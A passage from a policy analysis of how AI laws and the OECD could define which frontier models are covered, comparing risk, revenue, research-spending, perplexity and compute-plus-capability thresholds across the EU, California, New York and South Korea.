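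Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a good reason to start estimating AI risks now, but today's estimates aren't reliable enough to decide who has legal duties. British nuclear regulation uses two limits, an approach that might transfer more easily. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, and leaves the wide band between them to judgement.

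Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should mainly help regulators and companies decide where to set capability thresholds. To do this, they would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map the steps by which a model could contribute to the harm, and finally work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. The result depends heavily on the mapping step. In an invented example, a government accepts at most 0.5 percentage points of added risk of a mass-casualty attack per year and expects 20 groups to attempt one. A model could then add at most about 0.025 percentage points to each group's chance of success (0.5 ÷ 20). If the government expects 200 groups, the limit falls to 0.0025 points.

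Both figures are far too small to detect in a trial with a few hundred volunteers, so evaluators would have to test for a more visible ability instead. The tenfold uncertainty about the number of groups also makes the answer uncertain by a factor of ten. A company under pressure to release a model could pick the lower number in good faith, and Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce low estimates among the main arguments against relying on these thresholds.

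Someone must also choose the acceptable level of risk, by weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on safety. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that choice. Using a risk threshold to decide which models the law covers is also a problem, because a developer would have to carry out a full risk assessment to find out whether the law required one.

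### Revenue and research spending

Tests of the developer are much simpler, because companies already keep accounts and usually know well in advance whether their revenue will pass a given figure. However, the figure depends a lot on negotiation and can change even when the models' safety has not. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million.

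Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, which can cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI and miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Spending on frontier AI research avoids both problems in principle, because it measures the activity that worries legislators.

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would use such a test. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and it is a bill, not a law. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that legislators will consider it in 2027. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would cover a "very large frontier developer" that meets two conditions:

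- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A start-up with revenue of $200 million and research spending of $1.5 billion would avoid the full duties under SB 53 but meet the spending condition in SB 27. SB 27's duties would also be much heavier. From 1 April 2027, covered developers would have to keep the share of their computing used for frontier AI research below a cap, and wait for a set period before using a new model to speed up that research. The bill currently leaves both figures blank.

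Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they describe several ways around it. The spending test counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. If the start-up above moved $600 million of its research spending to smaller models, only $900 million would count, and the bill would no longer cover it. Covered developers could also let other companies do some of the research with their models, outside the cap. And each developer could choose its own method of measuring computing power, and nobody would independently verify the figures until October 2028.

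These critics want AI development to slow down, so they look mainly for companies the bill would miss. But the spending test could also cover companies it shouldn't. Ordinary accounts do not separate "frontier AI research" from other engineering, so a large company could struggle to show that it spent less than $1 billion on it. A revenue test is less precise but easier to audit.

Congress could make the question moot by overriding state laws on developing AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft that would do this for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it.

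### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity falls somewhere between compute and a capability test. Under this proposal, developers could agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal is about slowing development, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which models to cover.

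During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for the tokens that actually came next, calculated on text the model has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e^L, so either measure can be calculated from the other. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values mean better predictions, so a model crosses a threshold on either measure by going below it.

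OpenAI measures loss on its own source code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That seems a small improvement for such a large change in ability, so a loss threshold would need to be accurate to the second decimal place.

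The measure has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better training methods, which lower a model's loss even when the compute stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a commenter from the evaluation organisation METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Figures from different laboratories are not comparable, though. Anthropic's figure of 0.279 for three Claude Sonnet models is less than a third of the 0.904 for GPT-4o, but Anthropic measured it on its own code, which may be easier to predict. The laboratories may also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total penalty of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Mowshowitz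 notes a concern that this affects even OpenAI's series, because the company changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A shared test could fix much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for all frontier companies. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did something similar on a small scale, using 19 models with downloadable weights and adjusting for how each one splits text. The type of test text, such as code or web pages, hardly affected the results. For closed models, the companies would have to run the test themselves or give an evaluator access, and the text would have to stay secret so nobody could train on it.

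On 4 December Anthropic's Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that basing a limit on it has three drawbacks. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. If a loss threshold of 0.89 were used to decide which models the rules cover, it would include GPT-4.5 but leave out both o1 and o3.

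Ivanov's data suggest how quickly this gap could grow. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). A fixed loss threshold would therefore go out of date, as a compute threshold does. The sample contains no closed models, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them.

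Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily game the number by changing the training or the test format so that loss looks worse but the model stays as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be excellent at everything else. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but someone would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

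Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's objection applies more strongly to a cap than to a coverage threshold, because a covered developer could keep improving its pre-training. But a company just outside the threshold would still have some reason to focus on reinforcement learning.

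The two companies disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture progress after pre-training and is hard to compare across laboratories, and he wanted to combine it with other measures. Kaplan would add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. None of these three has an agreed test yet, so loss may be the easiest of the four measures to standardise, though it is not enough on its own to determine which models are covered.

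### A cheap filter followed by a capability test

Every measure fails in some cases, so several proposals use more than one. Bommasani and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as a first filter. Koessler and colleagues would follow it with capability tests and use risk estimates to help set the thresholds for those tests.

The level of that filter decides what the tests can find. Take six invented models and a hacking test on which a score of 60 or more triggers extra safeguards:

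| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score if tested | Filter at 10^26 | Filter at 10^25 | Filter at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 × 10^26 | 80 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| E | 1.5 × 10^26 | 50 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| F | 6 × 10^25 | 75 | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| G | 2 × 10^25 | 40 | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| H | 7 × 10^24 | 65 | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
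| J | 3 × 10^24 | 20 | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |

Three models (D, F and H) need the safeguards. With the filter at 10^26, evaluators test two models and find only D. At 10^25, they test four and find D and F. They must lower it to 10^24 to find H as well.

The lowest filter looks best only because the table has so few small models. Suppose we add 30 more models like J, and a thorough evaluation of each model takes two people a month. The middle filter then requires 8 person-months of work, while the lowest requires 72 and finds only one more dangerous model. A regulator without that many staff would have to shorten the tests, perhaps giving each model one attempt at a task instead of five. It could then test F and H and wrongly pass them. A filter that is too low can therefore also lead evaluators to miss dangerous models.

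Adding an alternative criterion to the filter would probably work better than lowering its threshold for every model. If H had been distilled from D, a rule covering models distilled from any model already over the capability threshold would select H and still leave out the 30 harmless models. South Korea and SB 27 instead require a developer or model to meet several conditions at once, which narrows coverage. Narrow coverage is easier to justify when being covered leads directly to heavy duties.

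A two-step design still leaves a period during training when any duty, such as protecting the weights from theft, has to depend on the filter alone. Testing during training would shorten that period. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), another California bill, AB 1, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place evaluators inside companies. Kaplan's reply also raises the idea of embedded evaluators.

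Governments could share the filter and the test without agreeing on the pass mark. If one country required safeguards at a score of 60 and another at 70, they would treat H differently but could rely on the same results for all six models. Either country could also change its mark later without new tests. If the countries had used different filters, one might have no result for H.

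## What has the OECD found about thresholds for advanced AI?

The OECD does not appear to have recommended a definition of the models governments should regulate, or a numerical threshold. It has mostly collected opinions on the subject, surveying experts and consulting the public in 2024. The experts broadly supported setting thresholds in similar ways in different countries, but they disagreed about how governments should use training compute.

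### From the consultation to the results

The OECD opened the public consultation on 26 July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, where 27 countries and 16 companies had committed to setting thresholds. Its launch post, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, noted that policies already used compute thresholds but that some people considered the numbers "somewhat arbitrary". The consultation closed on 1 October after an extension. The expert survey ran from mid-September to mid-October.

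In November the organisers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group. According to the meeting summary (OECD, 2024), some members asked whether thresholds are the right tool for every risk. They gave speed limits as an example of a good use, because risk rises substantially above a certain value. However, the danger of driving rises gradually with speed, and models likewise do not change suddenly at 10^25 FLOP. The example arguably shows instead that a speed limit is useful largely because drivers and police can both check it.

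On 7 February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) held a session on AI thresholds just outside Paris. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Participants compared AI with other industries and discussed how hard it is to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability. They also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

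The full results came out in August 2025, in a white paper by OECD staff and researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford.

### Who answered the survey

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 (43.8%) took part. They rated up to 98 statements on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"), or answered "I don't know". The scores below are averages, which is how the white paper discusses most results. A score of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree".

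Every question was optional, and many participants stopped partway. About 160 rated the first group of statements, and about 113 rated the last group. Of the participants who gave their background, 22% worked in the private sector and 61% lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Participants were well informed but did not speak for their governments, which might reject a common threshold that their own experts support.

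### Support for international harmonisation

Respondents clearly supported the statement most relevant to common criteria, that thresholds in different countries should, "as much as possible, be set in similar ways" (a score of 1.14). But they rated five other qualities higher. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56, the highest score in the survey), that governments update periodically (1.47) and can enforce (1.46), that rest on explicit arguments (1.42) and that allow for uncertainty (1.38).

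"Similar ways" is vague enough that someone could strongly agree whether they wanted a 10^25 FLOP threshold everywhere or only wanted governments to count compute by the same method. The result therefore shows support for some kind of coordination, but not how much coordination people wanted. Only one of the 45 participants in the public consultation called for harmonisation, so it also seems to have been a low priority for people who could choose their own topics.

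Regular updates to thresholds would make harmonisation harder. If countries agree on a threshold and then revise it on their own schedules, their rules will soon differ again, so they would have to coordinate the revisions as well.

### The role of training compute

Respondents were almost neutral about basing any threshold on training compute (0.28). They supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and "red lines" (1.01) much more strongly. Schuett and colleagues define red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds.

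Opinions on compute also varied more than opinions on any other statement. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was 0.97. It would have been about 1 if half the respondents had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed, and 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. The experts were therefore divided, but few can have held extreme views.

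There was much more agreement that compute should not be used alone to judge whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). No current law bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold, so this is a milder criticism of those laws than it may seem. The statement's opening, that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, gave a reason to agree and may have raised the score.

The experts gave moderate support (0.68) to using compute thresholds to find systems that need further scrutiny, which is closer to what these laws do. Here the private sector disagreed with everyone else, as it did on several other statements:

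| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to find systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

With 98 statements to compare, a few differences would look significant by chance. These differences are large, at 0.78 to 0.96 points, but the private-sector group probably had only about 25 people. If five of them had somewhat agreed with a statement instead of somewhat disagreeing, the group's average would have risen by 0.4. The group also wasn't limited to AI developers. Participants who agreed to be named included people from the consultancy PwC and from Holistic AI, as well as from Google and Microsoft. Companies may dislike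 compute thresholds because of the duties that follow, or because they know how misleading compute can be, and the scores don't distinguish between these motives.

### Who should set thresholds and check them

Respondents firmly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments took over (−1.03). They also leaned against leaving the decision to governments (−0.42) and were neutral about governments setting the outer limits while companies fill in the details (−0.03). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

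A panel can advise on a legal threshold, but a legislature, or an authority it empowers, has to adopt one, so the scores for advice may be more useful in practice. Respondents most wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28) and intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD (1.19). AI companies scored 1.12 and the general public 0.66. Almost half of those who gave their sector worked in academia or civil society, and most invitees belonged to the OECD's network, so this ranking may partly reflect who responded.

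The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold. Support fell to 0.46 when the statement allowed unaccredited auditors. The experts wanted checks before a system's release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30), but only weakly supported checks before training (0.46).

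That last score is awkward for the EU and California, whose rules can apply to a training run that has only been planned. But most kinds of threshold, unlike compute, cannot be checked until there is a model to test, so respondents who doubted the value of compute had little reason to want an early check.

### How many thresholds there should be

The experts leaned against a single compute threshold (−0.53) but showed little support for two or more (0.24). The statements about these options also drew the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, at 12.4% and 13.7%. The results weakly support the EU's use of one compute threshold for ordinary GPAI models and another for those with systemic risk, but they do not show where either threshold should be set.

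Respondents were more confident about other kinds of threshold. They wanted different thresholds for different capabilities (1.06), several tiers of capability threshold (0.90), and different risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

Some of the experts' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. They supported a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower level below which a developer need do nothing more (0.91). But they were neutral on having two tiers of risk threshold, "one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks" (0.02). Some may have wanted more than two tiers, an option that scored 0.50. Even so, similar ideas received such different scores that small gaps elsewhere in the survey may not mean much.

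### What a developer should report

If a system exceeds any threshold, respondents thought its developer should say so publicly (0.81). Their support for notifying particular bodies depended on the kind of threshold:

| Threshold exceeded | Notify the company's board | Notify an independent public body | Notify the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Not asked | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Capability | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
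| Red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 |

Support was lowest for compute thresholds, presumably because a large training run is only indirect evidence of danger. Respondents supported extra risk assessments after a developer crosses a compute threshold (0.97) slightly more than they supported having it notify anyone. For capability thresholds, they also wanted developers to add safeguards (1.23) and prepare a safety case (0.97), a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

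They were neutral (0.00) on whether a company should be barred from releasing a system simply because it exceeds a risk threshold, given that methods of estimating risk are unreliable. They much preferred that the company examine such a system further before releasing it (1.49).

None of the 98 statements was about what a notification or a public report should contain, so the survey cannot show whether experts who want similar thresholds also want similar documentation. Schuett and colleagues suggest that outside verifiers would probably need information about the system (from a model card, for example), test results, details of the safeguards, and the thresholds.

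### What the public consultation added

The consultation asked 45 participants six open questions, and two analysts sorted the replies into themes. Participants were divided over compute in much the same way as the experts. Nineteen mentioned that compute allows an assessment before development and release, while 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk and 14 thought such thresholds could quickly become outdated. One warned that setting the threshold too high would make it "a decorative measure". Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds combined with other kinds of threshold, while three considered them sufficient alone and four strongly opposed them.

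The replies were most useful on subjects the survey had covered only briefly. Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where a system is used and how many people it reaches, and 11 suggested basing them on its autonomy. Five proposed economic impact, including the value AI adds by automating research and development. For systems above a threshold, 15 asked for continuous monitoring and testing, and 13 for accountability and liability rules. Only five wanted mandatory third-party evaluation, although the experts in the survey had strongly favoured outside verification.

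Anyone could take part in the survey, but several contributors were already prominent in the debate. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Heim and Hooker, whose opposing papers on compute thresholds were among the three works participants recommended most. The most recommended was the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. Schuett also led the survey, and Anderljung took part. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that the survey's support for using compute only as a first filter is not fully independent of the earlier papers that recommended it.

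### Leading questions and loose terms

Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". They acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that a long list of statements about how to design thresholds may have implied that they are. Some respondents questioned whether thresholds are suitable in their written comments. Four thought the fixed answers left no room for people who rejected the survey's assumptions.

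Respondents may also have understood the terms differently. The questionnaire supplied definitions, but some companies use "risk threshold" for what others call a capability threshold. "Future-proof" could mean that a threshold lasts or that governments keep updating it, and the survey used the second meaning. The questionnaire also defined a threshold as a point above which additional mitigations are necessary. A compute threshold that leads only to testing does not quite fit that definition, which may have lowered the scores for compute thresholds.

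The survey also cannot settle whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because none of its statements included a proposed number. It described advanced AI as highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That description was meant to guide respondents and would be too vague for a law.

The answers are now more than two years old, and the OECD does not appear to have repeated the survey. Anthropic's later disclosure about its training runs further supports the experts' doubts about compute.

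### Could the OECD's capability indicators define a threshold?

In June 2025 another OECD team, which studies education and skills, released a set of AI Capability Indicators. These are nine scales that compare AI with human abilities, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* explains that 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped develop the scales and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The OECD still labels this version "beta".

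The first ratings reflect the state of AI in November 2024. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, reproduce them:

| Level | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; physical manipulation; robotic intelligence |

These levels might appeal to legislators because they describe what AI can do in words a non-specialist can follow. Human abilities also change slowly, so the scale would not shift with every new model, unlike the EU's comparison with "the most advanced models". The OECD suggests that the indicators could help governments implement the EU AI Act and identify levels of performance that raise safety concerns.

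But they could not define a legal threshold in their present form. They rate the state of the art across the whole field, including robots and specialised systems, rather than individual models. If a law covered every model at level 4 for problem solving, a developer would have no official test to run. The OECD relies on expert judgement where tests are missing, so two panels could rate the same model differently, and the developer would have no objective way to contest the result.

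The scales also measure the wrong things for this purpose. The OECD designed them to show how AI might affect education and work, so none of them covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. To reach a level, AI must perform robustly and reliably across all aspects of the ability up to that level. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws but unreliable at other kinds of problem could therefore stay at a low level. Speed might not raise its rating either, since the OECD notes that AI at the bottom levels is often already faster and more accurate than people.

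A threshold would also be very coarse because there are only five levels. In late 2024, a threshold at level 4 would have covered nothing, while one at level 3 for language could have covered many models. Nobody knows when AI will reach the next level. Hobbs and colleagues considered four scenarios for 2030, from a plateau to AI that matches or surpasses people at most things, and found too little evidence to rule out any of them.

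Keeping the ratings current is another problem. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but Hobbs and colleagues were still using the late-2024 ratings in February 2026. The indicators might work better as a reason to review thresholds than as thresholds. For example, a government could agree to reconsider its compute threshold whenever the OECD raised its rating for problem solving. The OECD also plans to start developing tests in 2027 for levels that existing benchmarks do not cover well. Tests that any evaluator could run on a single model would remove one of the main obstacles to using the levels in law.

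### OECD work in 2026

The OECD does not appear to have recommended a threshold for advanced AI in its 2026 publications. Its list of AI publications shows ten items dated between 10 February and 17 November, and none of their summaries mentions thresholds. Two are about AI compute, but their summaries describe government policy on computing and its role in AI progress, not legal limits on training.

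Work on the capability indicators has stayed close to its original subject. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists the OECD team's priorities for the year as keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks and skills. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the indicators to estimate how close AI is to the abilities that different occupations require. The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code, now in version 2.0, but the framework collects information only from companies that choose to take part.

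In a guest post on the OECD's website on 4 December, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that for many emerging AI risks nobody can confidently estimate either the probability or the severity of harm. This is a reason to be cautious about risk thresholds in particular. They describe a guide that advises governments to put more effort into reducing society's vulnerability and limiting how far harm can spread. The post is not the OECD's official view, but its concern matches one of the survey's clearer results, in which experts agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23).

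## How could OECD work change national and EU definitions?

The OECD has influenced the wording of AI laws before. In November 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and several later laws use very similar words. Governments would find it harder to share a threshold, because they would have to keep revising it together and their legal powers to do so differ. South Korea can change its compute threshold by decree, and the European Commission can change the EU's unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California and New York would each have to pass a new law.

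### How the definition of an AI system spread

The OECD's first definition, from 2019, described a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans define. The 2023 version also covers implicit objectives, which nobody has written down. The OECD's example is ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too.

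| Text | Defines | Objectives | Examples of outputs | Environments | Mentions adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | AI system | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual | No |
| OECD, 2023 | AI system | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual | Yes |
| EU AI Act | AI system | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual | Yes |
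| Council of Europe convention | AI system | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI system | "A given objective" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | AI model | Explicit or implicit | None | Physical or virtual | No |

The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, use the OECD's 2023 definition with only small changes. South Korea's definition combines the OECD's 2019 and 2023 versions. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a system that "infers" its results and has some adaptability, as in the 2023 version. But its wording on objectives, outputs and environments is closer to the 2019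 version, although the Act passed more than a year after the revision. Some of this wording may be due to the translation.

California and New York use almost the same words to define an AI model instead of a system. California adopted this wording in a 2024 law, AB 2885, to make the definition of AI uniform across several of its statutes. It then reused the wording in SB 53, from which New York took most of its definitions. The New York State Senate's bill does not mention the OECD, so readers would have to recognise the wording to know where it came from.

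The OECD and the EU influenced each other. In June 2023, five months before the OECD's revision, the European Parliament proposed a definition that already included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Parliament also proposed aligning the term closely with the work of international organisations. Its text did not include content, adaptiveness or inference from inputs, which are in both the OECD's revised definition and the final AI Act.

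The OECD timed its revised definition of AI to influence laws that governments were still negotiating. It updated the definition before finishing a wider review of its AI principles, partly to encourage alignment with the EU and Japan. Within days, the IAPP news item *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) cited a report that the new text would inform the AI Act. By December, a draft of the Council of Europe convention also used the definition. The OECD took part in the convention's negotiations, and the European Commission represented the EU, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The convention's signatories include the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

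### Could a number spread the same way?

An OECD recommendation might make one threshold the obvious choice for governments. The threshold of 10^26 operations has already spread from a US executive order to California, New York and South Korea without any international agreement. When South Korea chose it, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited "overseas regulatory trends" and listed both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. Officials evidently look at foreign thresholds, but with two to choose from, they can pick the one that suits them.

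Keeping the number the same across governments after the first revision would be much harder. The OECD revised its definition after about four and a half years, which is not a problem for words such as "machine-based system". But if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated, it falls about a hundredfold in that time. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 to keep covering models of the same ability. If one government made that change and another did not, their thresholds would be further apart than the EU's and California's are now.

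A new threshold also creates more obvious burdens than a new definition of an AI system. The definition determines what counts as AI, but most duties depend on other provisions. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would place new duties on companies that could tell in advance they would be affected, and they would have good reason to oppose the change.

Shared wording also leaves room for different interpretations. The OECD wrote an explanatory memorandum on its definition, and the European Commission published separate guidelines on the nearly identical one in the AI Act. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, draws on both documents. Regulators that share a compute threshold could likewise disagree about which operations to count. An agreed method for counting them would probably last longer than the threshold itself.

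### How the EU could change its rules

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to update the systemic-risk thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding rule that it makes under a power in an existing law. It can use the same power to add benchmarks and indicators for judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities.

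The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany, which have wanted a higher threshold, could not block a lower one by themselves.

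An OECD recommendation would justify a delegated act only if the Commission could also point to technological developments. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173* traces the Commission's power to adopt such acts to Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows them to change only the non-essential parts of a law. Replacing 10^25 with another number should be acceptable, since Article 51(3) provides for it, but changing the effect of crossing the threshold, so that a model must be tested before the full duties apply, would probably go too far.

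Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also amend Annex XIII, the list of criteria it uses to designate individual models, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text. It could add an internationally agreed test, which would make it easier to designate a dangerous model that used little compute. Amending the annex also requires a delegated act, so Parliament and the Council have the same right to object.

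The Commission's guidelines are the easiest documents to change because neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them, although a provider could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court. The guidelines contain the rules for counting compute, the indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP and the one-third rule for modified models. The Commission could therefore adopt an OECD method of counting compute fairly quickly, but it could not use the guidelines to replace the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which is in the Act.

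### How California and New York could change theirs

SB 53 gives international standards a formal but weak role in the yearly review of its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the review clause. Under that clause, the review covers whether the definitions reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". The clause mentions similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, but not those in other countries' laws.

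The California department does not have to consider the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in its review, though it could learn about that threshold from the companies and academics it consults. It would probably have to consider an OECD threshold, because the OECD describes its AI principles as an intergovernmental standard and a recommendation on thresholds would have a similar status. An OECD recommendation could therefore bring the EU's figure into the review even if the OECD only repeated it.

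According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed this power and left the department to recommend changes. Legislators who would not trust their own Attorney General with this power are unlikely to let an international committee change the threshold automatically. The legislature can block a recommendation by doing nothing, and the governor can veto a bill that adopts it.

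The department accepted submissions for its first report, due by 1 January 2027, only until the end of May 2026. A new OECD proposal would therefore have to wait for the following year's report, unless the department considers later developments on its own initiative.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. From 1 January 2028, its yearly reports must include any changes it recommends to the law, but the Act doesn't direct it to consider international standards. The office can make rules to implement the law and may ask covered developers to report or publish more information. It has no express power to rewrite the definitions, so the legislature and the governor would have to approve any change to the threshold.

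California and New York already have a way to let developers comply with federal rules instead of the state's own, but only for incident reports. A state office must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's requirements. *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the New York version. Legislators could write a similar clause for an OECD method of counting compute, which would be less controversial than letting the OECD set the threshold.

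### How South Korea could change its rules

South Korea's threshold is easier to change because it is in the Enforcement Decree, not the AI Basic Act itself. The science ministry drafts amendments to the decree, and the president issues them after cabinet discussion. The National Assembly does not vote on them, although it can change the Act if it disagrees. The original decree took ten weeks to go from the ministry's formal draft to the president's signature on 21 January 2026, including a public comment period from 12 November to 22 December 2025.

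The working group reviewing the Act would be a suitable place for the government to discuss an OECD proposal. The ministry set it up in March 2026 with academics, industry associations and civil society groups (BSA, 2026). However, an amendment to the Act could supersede any new decree, since one bill before the Assembly would let the state designate high-risk models instead.

### An invented OECD recommendation

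Suppose the OECD recommends in 2027 that governments use a compute filter followed by a capability test. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would take an agreed hacking test, and the full set of duties would apply only to models that scored at least 60. Two new models, K and L, were each trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. K scores 70 and L scores 30. Each is its developer's only model, and each developer has revenue of $2 billion.

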